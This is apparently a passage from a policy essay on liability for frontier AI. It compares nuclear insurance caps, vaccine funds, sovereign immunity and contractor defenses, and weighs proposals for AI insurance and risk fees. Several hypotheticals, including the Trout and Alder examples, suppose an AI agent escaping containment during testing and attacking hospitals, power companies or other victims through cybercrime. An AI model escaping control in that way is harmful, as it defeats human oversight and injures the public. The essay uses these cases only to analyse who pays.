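Both papers support the claim that liability can reduce innovation, but they don't measure whether patients were worse off. Some of the implants that were never developed would have saved lives, and others might have failed like the jaw implants that led to the lawsuits.

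For AI, the implant case is mainly a warning about suppliers. If a bankrupt lab's victims could sue the companies that provided its chips and data centers, those companies might stop serving any lab they considered risky. That would be useful only if they could judge the risk well. DuPont's lawyers knew little about the jaw, and a chip company may know little about how a lab tests its models. The strict liability rule in the Future of Life Institute's bill exempts infrastructure providers, as well as universities and businesses that merely use the models. Shielding suppliers is much easier to defend than shielding developers, because developers make the decisions about safety.

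Vaccines are the example most favorable to liability shields. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), Americans filed nine product liability suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but were filing more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three domestic manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

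Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must first bring their claims to a federal program, which pays for recognized injuries without proof of fault. The program is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, and it has paid more than $5 billion. A family can reject the program's award and sue, but under *Bruesewitz* it cannot claim that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

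The supply of vaccines recovered, and a safer whooping cough vaccine replaced the old one during the 1990s, so manufacturers kept improving their products after they gained protection. It is hard to tell how much the Act contributed, because Japan had used the safer type of vaccine since 1981 and American regulators had to approve it and then recommended it. This evidence is also weaker than the aviation study, which had planes under 18 years old as a comparison group, because there were no similar vaccines outside the program.

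The vaccine bargain also came with protections that proposals for AI often lack. Regulators test and license every vaccine before anyone can sell it, and a vaccinated child helps to protect other children, a benefit the manufacturer cannot charge for. SB 3444 included neither licensing nor a fund for victims. A fund for AI would also be harder to design. Vaccine injuries are rare and familiar enough for officials to list them in a table, with the number of days within which each should appear, but nobody can yet write such a table for frontier AI.

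## Capped liability with compulsory insurance: the nuclear model

Congress protected vaccine makers by moving most claims out of court and into a fund, but it protected the nuclear industry by limiting how much reactor owners can owe for an accident. The owners must still carry insurance, and they have very few defenses against claims. Several writers want a similar arrangement for frontier AI.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

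The usual argument in the 1950s was that no company would build commercial reactors without a limit on its liability. Congress set that limit in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the current system.

If a reactor has a severe accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public, its owner must waive most of its legal defenses, so the victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The owner's coverage also pays if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident.

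The first $500 million comes from the site's own insurance policy. Owners must buy as much liability cover as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site.

The other $9.5 billion comes from a pool covering all 95 of the industry's reactors. Owners contribute an equal share for each reactor, here $100 million. They pay nothing until an accident happens, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims would wait just over four years for the last of the money.

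If the damage is greater still, the shares rise to a limit of about $158 million per reactor, after which a 5% surcharge can apply.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's own policy | Private insurers | $0.5bn |
| Pooled payments | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75bn |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

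The industry therefore owes at most about $16.3 billion for one accident. The Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify whether taxpayers or the industry would fund it, and Congress could decide to provide none.

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar disaster at one American site would count as three accidents with a combined liability limit of $47.8 billion, leaving Congress to decide what to do about the other $42 billion or more.

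No American accident has used up even the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families within days. They gave families cash for living expenses and also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total cost of claims and litigation, which ended in 2003, at about $71 million.

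The newest reactors get better terms. A reactor of less than 100 megawatts needs a policy of at most $74 million and does not join the pool. The government pays for damage above the policy, up to a total of $560 million, so taxpayers do insure these plants.

### What the limit is worth

A liability cap is a subsidy because the industry would otherwise have to insure against the largest accidents or bear that risk itself. Its yearly value is the average damage above the limit. If only one kind of accident is possible, with a yearly chance *p*, damage *D* and a limit *L*, the value is

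*p*(*D* − *L*)

For a $100 billion accident with an annual chance of one in 100,000 per reactor, this comes to 0.00001 × $83.7 billion, or about $840,000 per reactor each year. If the chance is one in a million, it is about $84,000.

Some defenders of the Act have denied that it is a subsidy, since no accident has ever exceeded the limit. Writing for the Cato Institute (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes replied that someone who offers to pay his car insurance is helping him whether or not he crashes. That is surely right, but it leaves open how much the help is worth, and the published estimates are far apart:

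| Estimate | Limit at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $560m | $60m |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $7bn | $22m |
| The same, as corrected by Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7bn | About $2m to $6m |
| Congressional Budget Office | $10bn | $0.6m |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve to what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the regulator's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to estimate the cost of covering damage above the liability limit. In a comment with the same title, Heyes and Liston‐Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

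The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the industry's record. If Dubin and Rothwell's estimate fell by $38 million only because the limit rose from $560 million to $7 billion, then accidents must cause an average of $38 million of damage per reactor each year within that range. An accident can cause at most $6.44 billion of damage within the range, so each reactor's yearly chance of an accident that reaches it would have to be at least 38 ÷ 6,440, or 0.6%. A fleet of 100 reactors would then have such an accident about every two years, and the United States has never had one. Part of the discrepancy may arise because insurers charge more than the average loss when they are unsure of the risk. Dividing the $38 million by ten gives an accident about every 17 years, which still looks high but is not absurd.

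Heyes doesn't have much confidence in his own correction either. He wrote in 2002 that he knew "squat about nuclear power" and that the true subsidy might well be ten times his figure. Both estimates assume that the insurance premium reflects the real odds of a meltdown, but Heyes thinks nobody at the insurance company knows those odds.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* based its $600,000 estimate on engineering studies of how often reactors fail and how much damage they would do, rather than on insurance premiums. It warned that this figure was imprecise, but found that even one ten times higher would add only about 1% to the cost of a new plant's electricity.

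A liability cap for AI would be even harder to value. Nobody sells insurance for a trillion-dollar AI disaster, so there are no premiums to extrapolate from, and nobody has an engineering model of how often such a disaster would happen.

Apart from its cost, pooling weakens an operator's incentive to consider the hazards of its own plant. In the $10 billion accident, the owner of the reactor pays $100 million into the pool and the owners of the other 94 pay $9.4 billion. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that this leaves the operator with no such incentive, though the owner would also lose a reactor and have to clean up the site. Heyes is right that these losses are far below $100 billion. He would rather give the industry "a big pot of cash," which would not weaken its incentive to take care.

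### Strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear system to frontier AI developers. Cristian Trout, who has since joined a company that insures AI risks, would apply it only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. Developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for them, and would have to carry insurance.

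Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if the cloud company or the business using the model was also at fault. This lets insurers offer more cover. If an insurer is willing to lose $1 billion on a single accident, and victims might sue five companies over it, the insurer can safely sell each company only $200 million of cover. If victims can sue only the developer, the insurer can sell it the full $1 billion. Exclusive liability would also have spared DuPont its lawsuits over jaw implants.

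The drawback is that a business that ignores the developer's advice and gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its systems would owe the victims nothing. Trout accepts this because he thinks the developer can prevent accidents at the lowest cost, and users can do less to prevent them as models become more autonomous. I would keep an exception for reckless users.

Compulsory insurance partly addresses the judgment-proof problem, since a developer that could never pay the damages still has to pay the premiums. Trout's other main reason for it is the winner's curse, the tendency for the winner of a contest to be whoever most overestimated the value of the prize.

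For example, suppose five labs are considering a model that would earn $250 million before accident costs, which would average $300 million, so nobody should build it. The labs don't know the cost of accidents and guess $100 million, $200 million, $300 million, $400 million and $500 million. Their guesses are right on average, but the two labs with the lowest guesses build the model. An insurer that charged every lab $300 million would stop them.

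Insurers can suffer from the same curse, because a lab will buy from whichever insurer has the lowest estimate of the risk. Trout answers that insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty, and that they would have to pool their money to cover risks this large, so a lab would have no cheapest insurer to choose. Nuclear liability insurance works this way. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of it and sends engineers to inspect the plants.

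Reactor owners also monitor each other, as expected when they share the cost of an accident. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute reported the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The limit on liability is the weakest part of the proposal. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so nothing is lost by capping liability well above its assets and requiring insurance. He also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

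But $200 billion is no longer well above what the largest developers are worth. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, an extra precaution could save the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company up to $600 million. A $200 billion cap would reduce that saving to $80 million, so they would reject the precaution at a price of $300 million, which they would have paid without the cap. Capping Anthropic's liability at $200 billion would have cost victims little in 2024, but it would be a real liability shield today.

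### A fee for risks that nobody will insure

Trout's second scheme, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, covers disasters too large for private insurers. The government would promise to pay for them, and any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run.

American nuclear law once had fees like this. The government charged each plant a fixed rate multiplied by its maximum power output. Trout points out that the only precaution these fees could have encouraged was building a smaller reactor. He wants the fee to reflect the actual risk.

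If the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion. A developer that reduced the chance to 0.04% would save $600 million. In the earlier example with three levels of care, even the developer with only $20 billion would choose high care, because it would have to pay for the average harm in advance instead of owing damages it could never pay.

The government would estimate the cost of each disaster itself but ask experts, including the developers, how likely it is. Developers have a reason to give low answers, and independent experts may not think hard about theirs. Trout would therefore use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to decide how much to pay each respondent.

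Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns a score of

log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

so it pays well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts think a training run has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but the average prediction was 20%, then "yes" scores log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about +0.41. "No" scores log(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.13, although most experts chose it.

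This rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the others predict, so she expects to earn the most by saying so. But this only works if she expects most of the others to be honest, so Trout would make sure that most respondents were independent. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could still lie to help each other, so Trout would heavily fine collusion and reward people who report it.

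The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. Under the formula he proposes, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project with one $4 million contribution gets $4 million, while one with four contributions of $1 million gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million.

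Trout recommends tying the fee to effective compute, the number of training operations adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses them. That risks repeating the flaw in the nuclear fees. If two labs train equally large models and only one tests them properly, charging both the same fee would not reward the careful lab. Trout also mentions individual fees, but experts could set them sensibly only if they knew a lot about each lab's precautions.

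The other problem is that even if the survey makes experts honest, they may still be wrong. Heyes's complaint about nuclear premiums applies here too, since a hundred sincere guesses about an unprecedented disaster may be based on very little knowledge. For extinction, the promise to pay would also be meaningless, and the fee would just be a tax on dangerous training runs. Trout acknowledges this, and a rough tax on a very large risk may still be better than none.

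### How far AI resembles nuclear power

Regulators know where all 95 reactors are and how much power each produces, so an equal charge per reactor is reasonably fair. Copies of an AI model are harder to count, because a lab can run a vast number of them and anyone can copy a model whose developer has released it for download. Charging each lab equally would be simple, but five labs differ from each other much more than 95 reactors do, and careful labs would resent paying a fifth of the bill for a reckless one.

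Nuclear accidents are also fairly local. A meltdown in Pennsylvania doesn't damage a reactor in Texas, and most of its victims live near the plant. But a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so it could cause losses in many countries on the same day. Foreign victims might sue in their own courts, where an American limit on liability would probably not protect the developer.

Frontier AI also differs from nuclear power in its engineering. An insurer can inspect the same pump every year for decades, but a lab may replace a frontier model before insurers have learned how it fails. Trout, however, compares AI with nuclear power when it was new, which is a fairer comparison, because insurers in 1957 sold cover with almost no accident record to work from.

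Price-Anderson covers nuclear accidents caused by theft or sabotage, and Kierans and colleagues note that operators whose security was inadequate remain liable for harm done by third parties. They see this as a precedent for holding AI developers responsible when someone misuses a model.

The difference in regulation worries me most. Running a reactor requires a federal license, and Heyes points out that limiting liability leaves the regulator mostly responsible for preventing accidents. The United States requires no such license for frontier models. Kierans and colleagues suggest federal certification, with a liability cap to encourage labs to adopt strict standards voluntarily. But a lab that found certification too demanding could decline it, whereas reactor owners must meet their standards. An American law that copied the cap but not the licensing would remove some of the developers'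 reasons to be careful without replacing them.

### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance creates moral hazard, but insurers can counter it by inspecting their customers, charging more for risky behavior, or refusing coverage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these measures reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

Insurers have a mixed record on safety. Car insurers jointly paid for a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars survive crashes. But other insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or helped clients avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. Trout cites research on oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when companies could not otherwise pay for the harm they do.

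Trout's main conclusion is that insurers can help only where a company's decisions are already distorted. Customers avoid products that hurt them, so companies already have a strong reason to prevent those accidents. Insurers can help more with rare, enormous accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. His example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

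He finds several distortions in frontier AI. Labs are racing for customers, and safety research costs a lot upfront while its benefits spread to competitors. A disaster at one lab could ruin the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did to the nuclear industry. Young companies backed by venture capital also tend to have overconfident founders.

He does not put the judgment-proof problem high on this list, a change of emphasis from 2024. The largest labs have enormous assets, while the most insurance any company can buy seems to be about $20 billion. A rich lab can already pay for a $15 billion accident, and $20 billion of insurance would cover very little of a $5 trillion one. Compulsory insurance would therefore most improve smaller developers' ability to pay, while its value for the largest labs depends on whether the insurer can change the labs' behavior.

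Trout therefore opposes a broad rule requiring labs to insure against everyday losses. He wants a narrow rule for catastrophes, preferably with a single specialized insurer. Under his rule, a lab could not comply by setting up its own captive insurer, since it would in effect be paying premiums to itself. He thinks the best form of insurer is a mutual, which its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents at member labs and pool safety research.

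A mutual insurer would give each lab a reason to care about the others' mistakes, and its staff could learn from incidents that labs would hide from the public. But it would also let a few dominant companies write rules that new competitors would have to meet. I'd want outsiders on its board and a regulator that could overrule it.

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain from more demand for AI insurance. He discloses this and says the company did not fund the research.

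### What insurers now cover

Private insurers are moving away from this kind of arrangement. Until recently, few insurance policies mentioned AI. A developer whose coding agent introduced a bug might claim under its cover for professional errors, and one whose model caused a physical injury might claim under general liability. Courts tend to favor the policyholder when the wording is unclear, and Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen by then.

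Insurance policies offer limited cover for catastrophes. They almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim.

Insurers have since begun to exclude AI by name. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained model that can create "text, images, audio, video or code." Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) expects many insurers to use the new forms because the industry relies heavily on Verisk's wording, though a company's other policies may still pay.

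The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute." According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it applies to policies for professional errors and for claims against directors, and it excludes claims over developing AI as well as using it. Policies with that clause would cover very little for a frontier lab. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* reports that AIG, Great American and Berkley have asked regulators for permission to exclude claims over businesses' use of AI.

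John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the government should help build an AI insurance market and that good cover would speed up the use of AI.

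New insurers are filling part of the gap. S&P Global describes Testudo, a startup that wanted to start selling AI liability cover early, while large insurers were pulling back. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports on a November policy for American businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf. The policy helps a shop whose agent makes a bad promise to a customer, but it is not for the lab that built the agent.

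As a result, the labs bear more of the risk themselves. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given some indemnities with no upper limit. Anthropic has therefore taken on other parties' risks while struggling to buy enough insurance for its own.

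### Altman's insurer of last resort

Sam Altman's remark about the government as "insurer of last resort" came from a conversation about nuclear insurance. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded on October 17, the economist Tyler Cowen said that the federal government insures nuclear plants and asked whether it would end up doing the same for AI companies. (For large reactors, private insurers and the owners actually cover the first $16 billion.)

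Altman answered that the government ends up in that role for anything big enough, "whether or not they are on paper," and that he expected the same with AI. But he said he meant it differently from Cowen and did not expect the government to write the policies, the way it might for nuclear power. When Cowen said he feared the government would be the insurer of first resort, Altman replied, "I don't want that either."

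The transcript only partly supports Altman's later denial that he had been talking about bailouts. Cowen asked about catastrophes, but Altman went on to predict the kind of rescue that governments improvise in a financial crisis, though he did not ask for one.

He predicted an implicit guarantee and rejected a formal government insurance program. The formal program could be the better deal for taxpayers. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster, so it is already insuring AI developers to some extent. Under Trout's second scheme, developers would at least pay for that insurance, and the riskiest would pay the most.

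## Who is liable when the state funds, buys or owns

If a bakery's van hits a cyclist, she can sue the bakery. If a town owns the van and employs the driver, she can sue the town only if it has agreed to be sued. Because of this rule, called sovereign immunity, a government's involvement in AI can act as a liability shield even if nobody intended it to.

Public funding does not by itself shield a lab from liability. A lab with a federal grant or loan guarantee is as liable for the harm it causes as any other lab, and the same is generally true of a lab in which the government holds shares. In 1824, for example, the Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against a bank even though the state of Georgia was a shareholder. Different rules apply when the government does the work itself or orders it from a company.

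### Suing the federal government

Congress allowed some lawsuits against the federal government in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. A cyclist hit by a careless postal driver can collect from the government much as she would from a private employer. But she can't get punitive damages, and she has to prove a negligent or wrongful act, so strict liability doesn't apply. A law that made frontier developers strictly liable would not cover a federal lab unless Congress specifically included it.

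The largest gap is the discretionary function exception, which keeps the government immune when its employees exercise judgment about policy, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused." The exception is meant to keep judges from second-guessing choices that belong to elected officials and their agencies. It is hard to say where policy judgment ends, and *The Discretionary Function Exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act* (Cass, 1987), a report for a federal agency, calls the provision a "continuing source of difficulty."

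In *Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the exception to aircraft safety. Two planes had caught fire, and the plaintiffs blamed federal regulators, who had relied on spot checks. The Court held that how much to inspect was a policy choice. By the same reasoning, victims probably could not sue a federal agency that tested an AI model and missed a danger.

A developer would have to become part of the government to get this protection. OpenAI and Anthropic would do so under Schneier and Sanders's plan, which would put their researchers on civil-service terms.

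### Fallout from the Nevada tests

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Congress had made the commission responsible for both running the tests and protecting public health, and left it to decide how to protect people. Residents downwind sued in 1979, after learning about their exposure, as Monson (1985) recounts in *Allen v. United States*. Nearly 1,200 named plaintiffs alleged some 500 deaths and injuries.

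The trial judge, Bruce Jenkins, heard 24 of the claims first. In 1984 he held the government liable in nine, rejected fourteen and left one open. He found that officials had given radiation badges to only some residents, had not systematically measured what people had inhaled or swallowed, and had decided against testing milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern."

Three years later, in *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine awards because it held that drawing up a safety plan was a discretionary function. It did not decide whether the officials had been careful or the fallout harmless. The plaintiffs could not point to any measurement or warning that the plans required and the staff had skipped. They argued only that the government could have made better plans, which the court thought "probably correct" but not enough. Judge Monroe McKay agreed with the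 result but plainly disliked it, writing that "the king can do no wrong" still held at the federal level in all but trivial matters. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

This rule gives an agency a reason to write vague safety plans. Victims may be able to sue if the plan requires staff to test milk every Monday and the staff forget, but they probably can't if it only requires "appropriate measures." A federal AI lab would have the same reason not to specify which test results require it to stop a training run. Congress could remove that incentive by putting the specific duties in the statute.

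Soldiers and civilians who had taken part in the tests sued the contractors instead, including the University of California. In October 1984 Congress made the United States the only permissible defendant in such cases, including those over past tests. The government then took the contractors' place and claimed its own immunity, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both steps (*In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation*, 1987). The government had been reimbursing these contractors for any liability, so the change saved taxpayers money at the plaintiffs' expense.

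### What the fallout victims received

Congress created a compensation program in 1990, 28 years after the last of those tests. It paid $50,000 to a downwinder with one of the listed cancers and $75,000 to someone who had taken part in a test. If the victim had died, the survivors shared a single payment. Claimants had to show only the diagnosis and enough time in an affected area, not that fallout had caused the illness.

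The Justice Department's *Awards to Date* (2026) lists 27,313 approved downwinder claims under the old rules, worth $1.37 billion, and 5,312 denials. The $50,000 payment stayed the same for 35 years, while consumer prices more than doubled. The law expired in 2024, but Congress revived it in July 2025 and raised both payments to $100,000. According to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025), Congress also extended the downwinder program to New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb had exploded eighty years earlier. By November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) had received over 67,000 claims under the new law, approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion.

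A $50,000 payment is half of one percent of Weil's figure of $10 million a life. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, which also pays people whose cancers had other causes. If fallout caused one in 200 of the compensated cancers, and every cancer it caused was fatal, the total paid would roughly equal the value of the lives lost. But most of the money would still have gone to compensate cancers that fallout didn't cause, and a family that lost someone to fallout got far less than a jury might have awarded.

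The payments also came too late to make anyone more careful. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, five years before the downwinders sued.

### Building what the government ordered

A company that works for the government can sometimes share the government's protection from liability. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact when his helicopter crashed off Virginia in 1983, but drowned inside it. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

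In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment matched them.
- The contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that weighing safety against combat performance is a discretionary function, and that contractors who had to pay for the government's choices would raise their prices. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the manufacturer had met the conditions.

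A lab that sells the Pentagon its standard model would probably not qualify for the government contractor defense. The majority in Boyle v. United Technologies gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number and so makes no real decision about the escape hatch. To qualify, the lab would need officials to approve a precise specification for the feature that later caused the harm. This is difficult for AI, because developers train a model's behavior instead of designing it part by part, and nobody can list beforehand everything the model will do.

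The defense fits best when the government asks for the dangerous feature. An example would be if the Pentagon ordered a version of a model without its usual limits on autonomous weapons, the lab explained the risks, and the model killed civilians because it lacked those limits.

The duty to warn gives a lab a reason to disclose the dangers it knows about, but not to look for others. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the government contractor defense would cover even a blatant defect if the contractor had missed it, and that official approval might be no more than "a rubber stamp."

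The Court refused to extend the defense in April 2026. A suicide bomber who worked for the contractor Fluor had wounded a soldier, Winston Hencely, at an American base in Afghanistan, and Hencely accused Fluor of negligence. The Court voted 6–3 to let him sue (Bracewell, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, federal law does not block a claim over conduct that the government neither required nor authorized. So a lab that carelessly let someone steal a military model could not escape liability just by pointing to its Pentagon contract.

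### Indemnity for defense contractors

Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets the government indemnify defense contractors. Indemnity is much better for victims than immunity, because a solvent government pays them.

For the government to indemnify it, a lab would need a contract that helps national defense. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Special procedures for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks* would also require the lab to identify such a risk in the work, list all its insurance, and show that the possible damages exceed the financial protection it can reasonably get. Officials would have to confirm that the lab was following the government's safety requirements, and only the head of the agency can approve the indemnity. The Pentagon uses a separate statute for research contracts, and a training run that it had commissioned would probably be covered.

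Anthropic could easily show that it can't buy enough insurance. Getting an agency head to sign would be harder, since the standard clause has no dollar limit. The clause covers only the risks that the contract defines, so a lab would get no protection for its business with ordinary customers.

The clause, set out in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), is surprisingly lenient on misconduct. If a lab's chief executive deliberately skips a containment test and an agent escapes, the lab loses its cover for damage to its own property and for claims by the government, but the government still pays the outside victims. This helps the victims but weakens the deterrent for the chief executive.

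### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made security products worried that one failure could ruin them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security limit their liability. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) reports that thousands of products and services have this protection.

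Suppose Birch, the rival lab from the earlier example, sells airports an AI system that examines luggage scans. The department designates the system as an anti-terrorism technology and requires Birch to carry $200 million of insurance. A bomber gets past the system and does $3 billion of damage. The victims can recover at most $200 million from Birch, with no punitive damages, and they can't sue the airport for using the system.

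Birch could go further and have the system certified. The department would review the system's design and safety, and courts would then presume that Birch had the contractor defense, even though it had sold the system to private customers. Victims could overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what Birch told the department.

A general-purpose model would have trouble qualifying. *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), in the U.S. Code, covers only products designed, modified or bought "for the specific purpose" of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. The protection also applies only after an act that the department classifies as terrorism, so it would probably not cover harm that an AI agent caused by accident.

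The Act may have a loophole, though. A lab could seek designation for a filter that detects people asking its model for help with nerve agents. If a terrorist got past the filter, the lab might argue that the cap also covers claims over the model, because the Act limits a seller's liability for "all claims" arising from the attack. A court might well reject this argument, but the department could settle the question in advance by stating exactly what it was designating.

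### One accident under four arrangements

Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test at Alder and wrecks computer systems at hospitals and power companies, doing $20 billion of damage. A $200 million containment system would have cut the chance of this from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $300 million of harm on average. Alder was careless but not reckless, and it has enough assets to pay. The table ignores insurance.

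| Arrangement | Who bears the $20bn | Who would have paid for containment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private lab, full liability | Its owners | Its owners |
| Private lab with a shield | Victims | Its owners |
| Lab half owned by the state | Private owners $10bn, taxpayers $10bn | The same owners, half each |
| National laboratory, indemnified contractor | Taxpayers | The laboratory, from its budget |
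| National laboratory, immune government | Victims | The laboratory, from its budget |

Under full liability, Alder's owners would spend $200 million to save $300 million. A shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 would remove that saving, leaving them only their reputation and their own computers to protect.

If the state owns half the company, the private owners still have a financial reason to buy containment, because their share of the savings would be $150 million and their share of the cost $100 million. That incentive weakens if they expect the government to rescue the company or change the law to protect its investment.

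The national laboratory has two rows because its legal position depends on Congress. Victims can normally sue the contractor or university that runs such a laboratory. Brookhaven National Laboratory's operating contract includes the 85-804 indemnity. If Alder's contract also included it and defined this risk, taxpayers would cover the damages. But Congress could make the United States the only defendant, as it did for the bomb tests, and victims might then get nothing. If civil servants staffed the laboratory, victims would get nothing unless someone had broken a specific rule.

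With the indemnity, the government as a whole has a good reason to pay for containment. The laboratory's director may not, because the $200 million comes out of this year's research budget, while the Treasury would pay any damages. The director still has other reasons to be careful, including the risk that the laboratory's operator will lose its contract. The University of California had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory since 1943, but lost sole control of it in 2006 after a series of security and management failures. Losing a contract is a serious penalty, but unlike damages, it doesn't grow with the harm.

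### The state as owner and regulator

If a $20 billion judgment lowers a company's value by the same amount, a government with a 50% stake loses $10 billion and one with a 5% stake loses $1 billion. If the government with the 50% stake could change the rules before the accident, an indemnity would cost it $20 billion, because it would pay the whole award, while immunity would cost it nothing. The stake therefore gives the government a financial reason to choose immunity, which is the worst rule for victims.

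A single judgment probably wouldn't sway Congress. Ten billion dollars is about $29 per American, and television coverage of a few thousand injured people would influence legislators more. The government also already has a similar financial interest, because a profitable company can usually deduct damages from its taxable income. A $20 billion award could therefore reduce tax revenue by up to $4.2 billion, and a 5% stake adds little to that.

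General rules are a bigger worry. If a strict liability law lowered the value of Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund by 2%, the fund would lose $140 billion and each American's yearly check would shrink by about $21. Voters would notice even this small loss, but not the accidents the law had prevented. If the fund held 5% stakes in the same companies, the check would shrink by about $2.

A public stake in an AI company would give regulators a reason to hesitate. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. If the danger turned out to be smaller than it looked, the official who gave the order would have to explain why a public fund, as well as private shareholders, had lost a large sum. Officials would therefore be tempted to wait for better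 evidence. Eastland reports that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, but the department would then be pursuing a company that its own government partly owned.

Some shields would let the government approve protection for a developer it partly owns. Under the Illinois bill, a developer could meet the conditions for protection through a federal agreement. If the federal government owned half of that developer, it would have an interest on both sides of the agreement.

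The fallout case suggests that money may not be the strongest source of conflicts of interest. The Atomic Energy Commission had no share price to protect, but it wanted to finish its nuclear tests, and it left milk untested to avoid alarming people. A government that relies on a lab for military or intelligence work could be just as reluctant to find a fault in the lab's model, even if it owned no shares.

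### Keeping the roles apart

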